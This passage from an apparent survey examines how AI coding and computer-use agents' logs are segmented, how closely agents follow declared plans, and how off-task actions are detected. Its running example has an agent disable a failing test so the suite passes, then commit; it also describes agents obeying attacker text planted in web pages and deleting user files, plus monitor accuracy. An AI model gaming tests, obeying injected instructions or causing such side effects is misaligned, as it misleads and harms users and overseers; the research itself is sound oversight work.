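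Readers need different levels of detail. A manager may want three groups for a long session, while someone investigating a deleted file needs to see a few commands. Nested intervals let a display show the broad names first and let the reader open them, but someone still has to decide which level appears on the first screen. Zheng and colleagues left the depth to the segmenter, and nearly all of its marks on CodeTraceBench had two or three levels.

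A level of grouping can be judged by whether it helps with a later task. Luo, Beechey and colleagues (2026), in *Subgoal-aware Memory Graph for GUI Agent*, divided past phone-app runs into subgoals, which they define as consecutive actions that share one intent. They argue that a single tap gives too little information about progress, while a whole run is too specific to reuse. An agent with no memory of past runs succeeded in 34.2% of attempts. Success rose to 36.8% with memories of whole tasks, 38.5% with single actions, and 45.3% with subgoals. This fits their argument, although the test had only 13 tasks. The benefit also depended on how the system stored the subgoals, since storing them in a plain list reduced success to 30.8%, lower than with no memory.

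A segmenter can also divide a log by the effects of each step, which requires less guessing about the agent's intentions. The CodeTracer system from Li and colleagues separates steps that only inspect something from steps that change the code or the environment. Inspections stay under the current state, and each change starts a new one. In the login-bug run, the edit to auth.py, the package installation and the edit to the test file would each start a new state, so the disabled test would be hard to hide in a longer group. Adding this tree of states to the system raised its F1 for finding faulty steps by about 18 percentage points across three language models. A person reading the log would get a more fragmented account, because one attempt to fix a problem can involve many changes.

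The evidence is thinnest for long runs, where users most need grouping. The benchmark logs that Zheng and colleagues used averaged between 8 and 52 operations. They also segmented 42 of their own long development sessions, which used 1.38 billion tokens, but had no human stages to compare the result with. The largest named activity held only 1.7% of the tokens. The work may have been that varied, or the names may have been too specific to group related work.

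### Merging upward, summarizing in one pass and working turn by turn

AgentPProf starts with the whole session and cuts it into pieces. DENSE, a system from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) that turns past runs into advice for another attempt, works in the opposite direction. It pairs each action with its result and puts the pairs in a queue. A language model decides how many items at the front of the queue serve one objective, and the system replaces those items with a titled summary. It continues to the end of the queue, then repeats the process on the summaries. It usually stops when the model judges that the remaining items are the main phases of the task.

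This keeps every action in the tree in its original order. But above the lowest level, the model decides what to merge by reading titles and summaries instead of the actions. If a summary lists the tests as passed and omits a skipped one, the mistake may carry into the higher levels. Liu and colleagues try to limit this with a later stage that goes back to the recorded evidence. This stage can mark an earlier problem as resolved only by citing an observation that shows the agent recovered.

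DENSE is also given the original task, so it can report missing work, which a segmenter with only the log cannot do. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the user asks for a data summary and a chart. The agent writes the summary, but every plotting tool it tries is unavailable. DENSE marks the summary as complete and the chart as unfinished. It would be less useful for the login bug, where the agent had planned the missing test but the user hadn't asked for it.

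Liu and colleagues tested whether the resulting advice helped agents retry a task. It raised the pass rate by 7 to 22 percentage points across four models. In tests with one of those models, replacing the tree with a single summary of the whole run lowered the pass rate by 3 points, so the tree seems to help agents somewhat. The researchers did not compare its groups with human ones, so it is unclear whether the divisions would make sense to a person.

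Marathoner, a system for training agents on very long tasks, uses a simpler method. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) give a complete log to a language model and have it list the major phases in one pass. They tell it to start a new phase when the objective, strategy or type of work changes substantially, and not to make a phase for each command. They then use another prompt to check whether any phase contains exceptionally valuable work, and the agent gets extra reward in training if such work happened late in the run.

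For each phase, the model must write what the agent did and what resulted, including any failure. A similar rule would improve the login-bug display, where a separate result under "Get the failing test to pass" could add that the test was still failing when the agent disabled it. However, the requested output has no action numbers, so an interface would have to work out where a phase began and ended before it could show the actions in it. Zhang and colleagues needed the phases only to calculate a reward.

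The small language model in the CodeTraceBench comparison, Qwen2.5-3B, worked turn by turn, updating a record of the current tasks without seeing what came later. Its B-cubed F1 of 0.650 was close to the statistical rule's, but it made the opposite kind of error. It tended to keep extending a group after the human annotators had started a new stage, which gave it high recall and low precision. Because it was also much smaller than the model behind Codex, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap between Qwen2.5-3B and Codex came from being unable to look ahead.

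### Names are guesses about purpose

B-cubed and boundary F1 do not take segment names into account. A segmenter could mislabel every stage and receive the same scores, so an F1 of 0.764 does not show whether "diagnose authentication" was an accurate description. Zheng and colleagues tested labelling separately by having another model, Qwen3.6-27B, choose from fixed lists. Its macro-F1, an average in which rare and common labels count equally, was 0.695 for task goals and 0.498 for individual actions. These results come from a different model and a narrower task, but they suggest that labelling can go wrong even when the possible answers are known.

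A free-form name is harder to score because several names may suit the same actions. The edit that skipped the failing test could appear as "skip test", "clean up tests" or "unblock commit". The first describes what the edit did, while the others guess at why the agent made it and make it sound either harmless or suspicious. If a segmenter describes effects where it can, readers have less to take on trust, but they may not learn why the agent spent an hour on something.

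Another test by Zheng and colleagues shows that names can help a reader find the right part of a log. They asked Grok 4.5 to rank the actions in 220 cases by how likely each was to have caused a failure. With AgentPProf's names as a guide and at most five groups to open, it read 53% of the text. With raw action names, it read 65% and ranked the actions about equally well. It ranked them best when it read the full log, with a mean average precision of 0.502 against 0.455 with AgentPProf's names. This score is higher when the faulty actions are nearer the top of the list. Both guided versions reduced the amount of reading but missed some evidence.

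### Too late to prevent the first mistake

Most of these systems analyze finished runs. AgentPProf can also work during a run, because Codex and Claude Code write their history files as they go, but Zheng and colleagues evaluated its main segmenter on complete logs. A live segmenter has less information because it can't see later actions. When an agent opens a settings file in the middle of writing a patch, for example, it may be making a quick check or starting a long investigation, and the next few actions usually show which.

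A segmenter can label an action only after the action appears in the log, so even an instant one can't warn users in advance, as a declared plan sometimes can. A live display could still help a user stop later actions, for example by showing that the agent has spent 20 minutes on the same login error.

### Working without the agent's cooperation

The method's main advantage is that it requires nothing from the agent. AgentPProf reads the histories that Codex and Claude Code already save. It can also use recordings from eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, which observes the operating system and network traffic and works with closed-source agents without changes by their vendors. A developer can therefore segment runs with the planning tools off, or old runs that nobody expected to review. The agent also can't make its work look better by marking a step complete.

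Codex segmented the 405 CodeTraceBench logs in 37 minutes, working on up to four at a time. It used an average of 29,754 input tokens and 573 output tokens per log, about 2.5% of the number of tokens in the logged runs. On a smaller test set, Zheng and colleagues cut the segmenter's token use by 20%, with little loss of quality, by giving it a short outline and only selected results in full. Once the marks exist, producing a new view of the same runs takes about a second.

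A segmenter can also apply the same names to hundreds of runs, whereas separate agents may describe the same step in different words. Zheng and colleagues used these shared names to compare 202 successful and 238 failed attempts at web tasks. "Recover interaction", which covered repeated searches, retries and mistaken navigation, made up 44.6% of the steps in failed runs and 12.0% in successful ones. The segmentation results broadly matched experts' separate judgements of which runs were stuck in loops. A simple rule for detecting repeated actions and errors matched those judgements just as well, so segmentation wasn't needed to detect the looping. It did, however, separate the kinds of failed recovery and identify the runs where each occurred.

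In another case, a profile of eight tool-use scenarios showed that 5 of 21 tool operations had failed with the same formatting error. An analyst who saw only the profile, not the logs, traced the error to the software layer that translated between the model and its tools. A one-line fix removed the errors and, in 23 new scenarios, reduced the agent's token use by 19% while task quality stayed within the limit Zheng and colleagues had set.

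## How often agents carry out the plans they state

A declared grouping works only if the agent does roughly what it announced. Two large studies measured how closely agents keep to a plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested plans that the agents wrote themselves, which is closer to the situation of a declared grouping. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built DENSE, tested a plan that came with the agent software and that the agents were instructed to follow. Their study, *Evaluating Plan Compliance in Autonomous Programming Agents*, provides better evidence about why agents depart from a plan, because the researchers altered the plan in several ways and compared the results.

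### Plans the agents wrote

Oota and colleagues used four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household chores in a simulated home described in text), Mind2Web and WebArena (tasks on websites), and SWE-bench Verified (real problems reported in open-source software). They tested three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. All three date from 2026, but none is among the strongest models available.

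Before acting, the agent chose one of four kinds of plan and wrote it out. A predefined plan is a fixed list, while a sequential plan can change after each step. A hierarchical plan divides the goal into subgoals with smaller steps under them, and a search plan sets out several alternative routes. The agent then chose one action at a time, as usual, with the plan in its context but nothing forcing it to comply. Codex and Claude Code don't enforce their checklists either, so this part of the study is the most relevant to them.

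A rule-based program, the verifier, then compared the plan with the log. It discarded any plan text that did not describe an action and tried to match each remaining step to a logged action of the right kind on the right object. A run passed only if every remaining step had a match and the matches came in the planned order. Extra actions in between were allowed. In one example, the agent planned to go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. It tried two countertops before it found the mug, and the rules allowed the extra stop. The verifier did not check whether an action succeeded, so a failed attempt to clean the mug could still count as a match.

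The login-bug run would fail this check because the agent never wrote the test to reproduce the bug. A loose matching rule might count action 8, the edit to the test file, as that step, but the run would still fail on order because the edit came after the patch.

The table shows the percentage of runs that passed. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result among the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 |
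|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27 | 53–92 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 28–45 | 62–73 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 | 4–11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25 | 33–48 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 | 0–4 |
| WebArena | 42–68 | 66–85 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 | 5–33 |

These numbers come from the study's detailed results, which sometimes differ from its text. The abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, but Gemma kept to the plan in only 12.1% of its SWE-bench runs. For WebArena, the text reports scores of 65.6–69.1% and plans averaging 3.3–3.8 steps, while the detailed results show 42.2–67.9% and 5.1–6.7 steps. The text attributes WebArena's higher scores to shorter plans, but in the detailed results its plans were about as long as those for the other benchmarks, so plan length can't explain the scores.

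The steep fall with plan length comes partly from the scoring, which fails a whole run for one missed step. If an agent had an 80% chance of carrying out each step in its proper place, however long the plan, it would keep a three-step plan in 51% of runs, a five-step plan in 33%, a seven-step plan in 21% and a ten-step plan in 11%. The Mind2Web results are close to these figures, so agents on that benchmark may have been about as reliable on each step of a long plan as on each step of a short one.

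The rate on ALFWorld fell faster than this simple model predicts. Many of the long plans were hierarchical. These averaged nine or ten steps, and Qwen and Gemma kept to them in only 4.6% and 0.8% of runs, so the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of nesting. The runs also had a limit of 24 actions, which left little room for detours on a long plan. A few of the longest plans were search plans, for which the test makes little sense. One had a route for finding a tomato in the fridge and another for finding it on the countertop, and an agent that finds the tomato on one route has no reason to carry out the other. Oota and colleagues warn against comparing search plans with the rest.

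The rules are also strict about sequential plans, the most common kind for some models. An agent that says it will revise its plan as it learns more, and then does so, can fail because it dropped a step from the original list. Even people often disagreed about whether a run had kept to its plan. The pass rates are best read as a rough estimate of how often an agent's first plan would describe the whole run, in order.

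### When the software enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues also built a separate executor for each kind of plan. An executor is a program that decides which step comes next and has the model work on it. Magentic-UI controls its steps in a similar way. The predefined executor goes through a fixed list of steps, while the sequential executor lets the model revise the remaining steps after each one. The hierarchical executor hands subgoals to separate workers. The search executor tries each rival plan from a fresh start, and a language model acting as judge picks the most promising attempt.

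The largest improvement was on ALFWorld, where DeepSeek solved 48% of tasks with an unenforced plan and 92% with the search executor.

| How DeepSeek worked on ALFWorld | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No plan | 44% |
| Plan in context, not enforced | 48% |
| Three attempts without a plan, best one chosen by a judge | 53% |
| Predefined executor for every task | 56% |
| Sequential executor for every task | 63% |
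| Executor for whichever kind of plan the agent chose | 72% |
| Hierarchical executor for every task | 84% |
| Search executor for every task | 92% |

Oota and colleagues got the 92% by using the search executor for every task, whatever kind of plan the agent had chosen, so it doesn't measure the effect of an agent sticking to its plan. The executor also made about three attempts per task, but extra attempts alone can't account for the gain, since three attempts without a plan reached only 53%. The fairest comparison is between 48% and 72%, because the agent chose the kind of plan in both cases and only the enforcement differed. Enforcing the agent's choice also helped in most other combinations of model and benchmark, though usually by less. DeepSeek's success rate rose from 36.0% to 41.5% on SWE-bench but fell slightly on WebArena, from 47.2% to 46.0%.

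The predefined executor held the agent most strictly to its original plan but helped least. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from dividing up the work, revising the plan or trying alternatives, rather than from following the first plan. The agents were also poor at choosing between these approaches. When Oota and colleagues randomly reassigned each model's choices to different tasks, success did not reliably change.

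An agent can leave a plan unfinished even when software enforces it. On SWE-bench, the predefined executor completed about 30% of the planned steps and finished the whole plan in 1% of runs. The hierarchical executor completed 16% of the steps with DeepSeek and 27% with Qwen. Oota and colleagues did not apply their verifier to the enforced runs because the software is designed to take up the steps in order. An interface built on such an executor could list each action under the right step and still leave most of the later steps empty.

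The sequential executor completed every step on both ALFWorld and SWE-bench, but the evaluator is instructed to judge completion against the plan as last revised, so an agent can reach 100% by changing the plan to match the work. Measured adherence therefore depends heavily on which version of the plan the evaluator uses.

The study also suggests that a sensible-looking plan tells a reviewer little about whether the agent will succeed. A language model graded the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. DeepSeek's unenforced plans averaged 2.84, although the agent solved fewer than half the tasks. Within each kind of plan, the correlation between grade and success was never above 0.18. This is weak evidence that plan quality does not matter, because many plans scored near the top of the scale, leaving little variation in grades to correlate with success.

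### A plan supplied by the developers

Liu and colleagues studied SWE-agent, a research framework for coding agents whose standard instructions contain a four-phase plan: find the relevant code (navigation), write a new test that shows the bug (reproduction), edit the code (patch), and run that test and further new ones (validation). The current version of the study covers 21,120 runs (an earlier version covered 16,991) and compares eight settings, including the standard plan, no plan, and plans with a phase missing, added or moved.

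The four models were DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, all released in 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to how closely the best current agents follow a plan. A newer model might follow instructions better, or it might depart from them more often because it identifies more reasons to do so.

To score a run, a program labels the actions with phases and reduces the log to a short string such as NRPV. The method comes from *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025), which represents each log as a graph of actions and then as a sequence of letters. If P is the set of phases in the plan, L is the set of phases in the log, and k is the largest number of planned phases that first appear in the planned order, then:

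```
phase compliance = |P ∩ L| / |P|
order compliance = k / |P|
phase fidelity   = |P| / |P ∪ L|

plan compliance  = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)
```

Phase compliance falls when the agent leaves out a phase. Order compliance falls when it starts phases in the wrong order, but going back to an earlier phase does not lower the score. Phase fidelity falls when the agent does a kind of work the plan does not mention. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, so a high score on one measure cannot fully make up for a low score on another.

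In one of the study's examples, the agent reproduced the bug before navigating the code, then wrote a patch and validated it. Three of the four phases were in order, so order compliance was 0.75 and the overall score was 0.91. In another example, the agent went straight from navigation to a patch and then submitted its work. Its phase and order compliance were both 0.5, because a missing phase also counts against the order, but the cube root raises the overall score to 0.63. The agent did half the plan, so the overall score is not the percentage of the plan it followed.

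### How the models differed

Devstral-small followed the standard plan most consistently, but it also did a lot of work outside the plan, mainly running the project's existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 rarely worked outside the plan's four phases but often skipped some of them. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction on easy problems and follow the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance overall.

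The same differences appear in the runs where Liu and colleagues repeated the plan to the agent every five steps. The first four columns of scores are averages for runs that solved the problem.

| Model | Phase compliance | Order compliance | Phase fidelity | Plan compliance | Plan compliance, unsolved runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
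| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Order compliance is almost the same as phase compliance for every model. Since a missing phase lowers both equally, these agents must have skipped phases much more often than they rearranged them. A display would therefore have empty steps more often than steps in the wrong order, at least with a plan this general.

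Under the standard plan, successful runs by Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 had significantly higher compliance than unsuccessful ones. The difference for DeepSeek-V3 was too small to rule out chance. For GPT-5 mini, successful runs had slightly lower compliance, probably because the model followed the plan more closely on problems it was more likely to fail, though this difference could also be due to chance. A reviewer therefore can't treat compliance as a sign of success without knowing how the particular model behaves.

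In the 16,991-run version of the study, compliance was also 13% lower on average on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Agents there gave up early on writing reproduction tests and relied more on existing tests. The two DeepSeek models often kept searching and patching without reaching validation.

### Removing, changing and repeating the plan

Without a plan, Devstral-small still went through most of the standard phases in order, and GPT-5 mini followed much of the same routine but often skipped reproduction. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned this workflow in training. High compliance therefore does not show that an agent was following the plan, because it might have done the same work without one. The problem may be smaller for plans specific to one task, such as fetching a mug and cleaning it, but even then the task suggests most of the steps.

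All four models solved fewer problems without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which already worked roughly as the plan recommended, and larger for the DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-R1 had a large drop even though it had followed the plan least. A plan can apparently help an agent that does not carry out all of it, perhaps by keeping the agent from submitting its first idea.

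Overall, agents did worse with a plan that left out a phase than with no plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced the bug more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out reproduction. They seem to have treated the omission as a hint to skip that phase, and they solved notably fewer problems. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out validation, which it normally used to catch and repair bad patches. DeepSeek-V3, which often skipped validation anyway, did only slightly worse.

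The results for DeepSeek-R1 are less useful. When the plan left out reproduction, the model wrote malformed tool calls in 349 runs, and many of these runs ended early. It also wrote malformed calls in 413 runs when Liu and colleagues only asked for a summary of the changes at the end. That request should not have made the bug harder to fix, so the model's poor results with altered plans may reflect its sensitivity to prompt changes more than the quality of the plans.

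Adding sensible steps to a plan could also make results worse. DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer problems when the plan included running the existing tests at the start and end. The long test output seems to have led it to repair the test environment instead of looking for the bug.

Repeating the standard plan every five steps helped all four models solve more problems. Liu and colleagues added the reminders because they suspected that a plan loses influence as file contents, error messages and earlier reasoning pile up after it. But compliance with the plan improved only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the other three models. The reminders may have helped those three do the same phases better, for instance by bringing them back from unrelated parts of the code. A score based on phases would not measure that improvement.

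A planning tool might have a similar effect, since each `update_plan` call in Codex acts as a reminder whose timing the agent chooses. Liu and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear whether agents lose any benefit when they no longer have such a tool by default.

### Scoring the login bug

The agent's four steps in the login-bug example closely match the phases that Liu and colleagues used, so we can score the run with their formulas. Actions 1–3 are navigation and action 4 is the patch. The run has no reproduction phase because the agent never wrote the test it had planned. Installing a package, skipping the failing test and committing the changes fit none of the four phases, so the calculation below counts them together as one extra phase.

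Whether the run includes validation depends on the definition of validation. The agent said only that it would "run the tests", and it ran the existing ones three times. If that counts, three of the four phases appear in the right order. Liu and colleagues require new tests for validation and treat running existing tests as a separate activity outside the plan. Under their definition, the run includes only navigation and the patch.

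| | Existing tests count as validation | Validation requires new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Phase compliance | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Order compliance | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Phase fidelity | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Plan compliance | (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.80)^(1/3) ≈ 0.77 | (0.50 × 0.50 × 0.80)^(1/3) ≈ 0.58 |

Both columns list the same ten actions, but the agent's score differs by almost 0.2 depending on how one word is defined. The first column is fairer for a declared grouping, because the agent said it would run the tests and did.

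A smaller uncertainty concerns the extra phase. Liu and colleagues label actions that fit no phase "General", but their paper doesn't explain whether this label lowers phase fidelity. Neither does the guide to their code, Intelligent-CAT-Lab's *Evaluating Plan Compliance in Autonomous Programming Agents*. If the label does not lower it, the first score rises to about 0.83. The second stays at 0.58, because running the existing tests would still count as an extra phase.

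Disabling the failing test was the most worrying action in the log, but it affected neither score. Without it, the package installation and the commit would still have made up the extra phase. The metric shows that some work fell outside the plan, but not whether that work was harmless.

### Why a good agent may depart from its plan

An agent usually writes its plan before it has learned much about the task. It may then find that the mug it needs is not on the countertop, or that a bug report already names the faulty line. Following the original steps would waste time, and updating the plan before every change of direction would also waste some.

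Some of the clearest examples come from problems that SWE-agent solved only when it had no plan. After repeated runs to reduce chance effects, 31 such cases remained across the four models. The standard plan told the agent to write a test that reproduced the problem, but the agent wrote an incorrect test and then kept changing the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues caution that the model may have seen some of these fixes during training, which would make skipping the test look more effective than it was.

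Devstral-small deviated in the opposite direction, often reproducing the bug first when the altered plan told it to patch the code before doing so. Its order compliance dropped to about 0.75 even in successful runs, though most programmers would prefer its order to the plan's. It still solved somewhat fewer problems than under the standard plan, so ignoring the bad instruction did not fully undo the harm. Liu and colleagues conclude that "strict compliance is neither necessary nor always beneficial".

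Other departures are plainly bad, such as skipping validation and submitting a broken patch. But an agent that does this can get the same score as one that skips reproduction because the bug is already obvious. A low score is also poor evidence of misconduct, because the agent may have changed its mind or may never have meant to follow the plan.

On ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, agents carried out every step of a six- or seven-step plan in order in only 4–31% of runs. This is evidence that the original plan would make poor headings for an account of the agent's work. In most of the other runs, a user who relied on the plan would be wrong about at least one step or its place in the order, even if the agent had good reasons for departing from it.

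## Unplanned actions, empty steps and outdated plans

A low adherence score shows that an agent departed from its plan, but not how. The agent may have done something that no step mentions (an unplanned action), ticked a step that no action carried out (an empty step), or changed its approach while the interface still showed the old plan (an outdated plan). These can overlap. In the login-bug run, the missing test is an empty step, but the plan was also outdated if the agent had decided against writing the test and never changed the list.

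### Aligning a plan with a log

Companies have a similar problem with procedures. An employer may have rules for handling expense claims and a database of what its staff did with each claim. In process mining, the study of such records, comparing the two is called conformance checking. The usual method is alignment, which is unrelated to aligning AI systems with human values. Adriansyah, van Dongen and van der Aalst worked towards this method in *Towards Robust Conformance Checking*, and *Conformance checking using cost-based fitness analysis* (2011) presented a way to replay a log against a procedure and list the skipped and inserted activities. The same three researchers defined alignment in general terms in *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis* (2012). Both *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) and *Computational Complexity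 of Alignments* (2026) still describe alignments as the state of the art.

An alignment goes through the plan and the log side by side and accounts for everything in both. In a matched move, an action carries out a step. A log-only move is an action with no counterpart in the plan, and a plan-only move is a step with no counterpart in the log. If x is the label of an action, y is a planned step and "–" means nothing, the standard costs are:

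```
(x, x)              matched      cost 0
(x, –)              log-only     cost 1
(–, y)              plan-only    cost 1
(x, y) with x ≠ y   not allowed

cost of an alignment = sum of the costs of its moves
```

The same plan and log usually have many possible alignments, and the method chooses the one with the lowest total penalty. In an example from Van der Aalst and colleagues, the procedure is to register a claim, examine it casually, check the ticket, decide and reject the claim. In one logged case, staff examined the claim thoroughly and paid it. The best alignment has a penalty of 4, because the thorough examination and the payment appear only in the log, while the casual examination and the rejection appear only in the plan. Penalties can also reflect how similar two activities are. If swapping one kind of examination for the other has a penalty of 0.8, the total falls to 2.8.

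For the login bug, suppose the agent must begin the four steps in the planned order but can spend any number of actions on a step and return to it later without penalty.

| Action in the log | Step in the plan | Move | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3. Search and read files | Find the cause | matched | 0 |
| – | Write a test that reproduces the bug | plan-only | 1 |
| 4. Edit auth.py | Patch the code | matched | 0 |
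| 5. Run the tests | Run the tests | matched | 0 |
| 6. Install a package | – | log-only | 1 |
| 7. Run the tests | Run the tests | matched | 0 |
| 8. Skip the failing test | – | log-only | 1 |
| 9. Run the tests | Run the tests | matched | 0 |
| 10. Commit | – | log-only | 1 |

The total cost is 4. To get a fitness score between 0 and 1, we divide this by the cost if nothing had matched and subtract the result from 1. With no matches, there would be ten log-only moves and four plan-only moves, for a cost of 14, so the fitness is 1 − 4/14, or about 0.71. Fitness gives credit for partial matches, unlike the all-or-nothing test that Oota and colleagues used. In the expense-claim data, only 455 of 1,391 cases followed one procedure exactly, but the procedure's fitness was 0.8 because most of the other cases shared most of its steps.

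The result depends on the rules for repeats. If each step allowed only one action, the cost would double to 8 and the fitness would fall to 0.43. There would also be nine ways to match the actions to the steps at that cost, because any of the first three actions could count as "Find the cause" and any of the three test runs as "Run the tests". The choice of test run would matter to a reader, since the first one failed and the last one passed.

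Alignment also requires labelled actions. A claims system records a payment as a payment, but an agent's log doesn't record that opening settings.py was part of finding the cause. An interface needs an attachment rule to decide that, and errors in the rule carry over into the alignment. If a loose rule counted the edit in action 8 as work on "Write a test that reproduces the bug", the alignment cost would fall to 3 and the most worrying action in the log would count as a matched move.

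When every move has a cost of 1, installing a package counts as much as disabling a test. Van der Aalst and colleagues suggest weighting the moves, so that skipping a payment counts more than skipping a minor check. A developer could likewise assign a cost of 10 to any action that disables a test, which would raise the login-bug total to 13. But the developer would have to think of this kind of action in advance. Alizadeh, de Leoni and Zannone point out in *History-based Construction of Log-Process Alignments for Conformance Checking* that such costs rest on human judgement, and they use past runs to set the costs instead.

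### Kinds of unplanned action

A log-only move may improve on the plan. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* notes that companies use deviations to find waste and rule-breaking, and also good practices that nobody thought of when designing the procedure. For agents, it helps to distinguish five kinds of unplanned action.

| Kind | What the agent is doing | Example while fixing the login bug |
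|---|---|---|
| Supporting work | Something a step needs but that is too minor to plan | Installing a package that the tests use |
| Retry | Repeating a failed action, perhaps with a small change | Running the same tests again |
| Newly discovered work | A job the agent learned about along the way | Changing a second file that also sets the session length |
| Drift | Moving gradually towards a different goal | Redesigning the login page |
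| Harmful side effect | Damaging or exposing something the user wanted left alone | Deleting saved accounts to get a clean test run |

The log often doesn't show which kind an action is. Skipping the failing test could be newly discovered work or drift, depending on the agent's reason. If the test was checking something important, skipping it was harmful whatever the reason. It is safer for an interface to describe the effect ("disabled one test") than to classify the action.

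Retries are a special case because they usually match a planned step. Running the tests three times adds nothing to the alignment cost above, and neither would running them 50 times. The agents that Zheng and colleagues observed making repeated login attempts could therefore have aligned perfectly with a plan that said "Set up access". Counting the actions in each step would reveal the repetition.

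### What each treatment hides

Attaching actions to steps by time places unplanned actions under the current step. This works well for supporting work, because most readers would expect to find the package installation next to the tests that needed it, but it also hides the disabled test and the commit.

An interface could instead put unplanned actions in a group named "Other". *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the plan-compliance study, uses a similar label, "General", for actions such as checking which software is installed. An "Other" group shows readers how much of the work was unplanned, but not where in the run it happened. In the login-bug run, the group would contain the package installation, the disabled test and the commit, and a reader who saw the installation first might not look further. Grouping would also separate action 8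 from the test runs on either side, hiding the best clue to its purpose, which is that the tests failed before it and passed after it.

Phase fidelity, one part of the compliance score, falls when an agent does kinds of work outside the plan, even if that work is useful. When Liu and colleagues removed reproduction from the plan, Devstral-small's successful runs still included every remaining phase, in order. But their fidelity averaged only 0.53, partly because the model often still reproduced the bug, which most programmers would consider good practice. When the plan explicitly included running the existing tests, the model's fidelity was 1.00, compared with about 0.80 in settings where it ran them without being told to. The score was higher mostly because the plan now covered what the model already did.

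The earlier login-bug calculation left open whether "General" actions lower fidelity. When the plan included the existing tests, average fidelity was 1.00 for all four models, in both successful and unsuccessful runs. At least one of those runs very likely included a check of the installed software, so "General" actions probably don't count against the agent. If so, the metric penalises only some unplanned work.

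Oota and colleagues' verifier ignores extra actions. This is reasonable for judging whether the agent carried out its plan, but it makes the verifier a poor test of whether the run was safe, because an agent could complete every step in order, delete the user's files in between, and pass.

The best compromise for a display is probably to leave each unplanned action in its place in the sequence and mark it as unplanned, so the reader sees it in context. However, an agent may take dozens of harmless unplanned actions in a long run, and readers will stop paying attention if every one is marked. The interface would need a way to pick out the few that matter.

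### Detecting off-task actions

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a program can do this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The paper compares each action with the user's request, not with the agent's plan. An action is on-task if it serves the user's instruction, has no unauthorized or unwanted consequences, and could reasonably contribute to the task, even if it is inefficient or fails. An unplanned action such as installing a needed package is therefore on-task, and a step in the agent's plan could be off-task.

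Their benchmark, MisActBench, contains 558 runs and 2,264 labelled actions, of which 1,000 are off-task. Ning and colleagues divide these into three classes:

- Malicious instruction following (562 actions), in which the agent obeys text that an attacker has placed on a web page, in a document or in a pop-up.
- Harmful unintended behaviour (210 actions), in which the agent causes damage through its own mistake, for example by exposing private information or deleting data.
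- Other task-irrelevant behaviour (228 actions), such as opening an unrelated application, which wastes time but does no direct harm.

For the attacks, Ning and colleagues ran agents on four existing security benchmarks and kept only the runs in which the attack succeeded. Harmful mistakes were too rare to collect this way, so they inserted unwanted actions into normal runs, based on 13 templates such as deleting a file or changing a system setting. In one example, the user asks the agent to save a video's subtitles as a separate file. The agent does so, checks the result, and then deletes the original video as if tidying up. If the plan had listed only "extract the subtitles" and "check the file", the agent would have completed every step and also deleted the video, which was not in the plan.

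Three people labelled each action and agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.84). They were told not to count setup, exploration, recovery from errors or ordinary finishing touches as off-task, and to give the agent the benefit of the doubt if an action could plausibly help. Agreement may be lower on real work, where fewer cases are as clear as a successful attack or a deliberately inserted deletion.

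The best detector was the researchers' own system, DeAction, running on GPT-5.1 Thinking. It inspects each action before the agent takes it, using the user's request, the current screen and a short summary of what has happened so far. It found 76.8% of the off-task actions, and 89.9% of its alarms were correct. Task Shield, an earlier method running on the same model, found 73.6%, but only 61.3% of its alarms were correct.

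DeAction caught 90% of the actions that followed malicious instructions, 74% of the harmful mistakes and 68% of the irrelevant actions. (These figures imply an overall rate of about 81%, so they probably come from a different setup than the 76.8%.) DeAction was much worse at telling these classes apart. Of the actions it flagged correctly and classed as harmful mistakes, only 41% belonged in that class. An interface could use such a detector to suggest which actions to check, but not to reliably separate harmful actions from irrelevant ones.

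The share of correct alarms would also be much lower in ordinary use. About 44% of the labelled actions in MisActBench are off-task, far more than a user would normally encounter. The published results imply that DeAction wrongly flags about 7% of on-task actions. If only 2% of an agent's actions were off-task and the error rates stayed the same, about four out of five alarms would be false. In live tests without attacks, a version running on GPT-5.1 Instant flagged 16% of all steps. This did little harm in the tests, because the agent received feedback and tried again, and it completed about the same number of tasks. But at that rate, a person reading a log of 100 actions would have about 16 warnings to check.

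Drift is hard to detect one action at a time. Ning and colleagues note that actions can seem harmless on their own and become unjustified only when the agent repeats or combines them. DeAction's running summary may help, but Ning and colleagues leave detecting long-term drift directly to future work.

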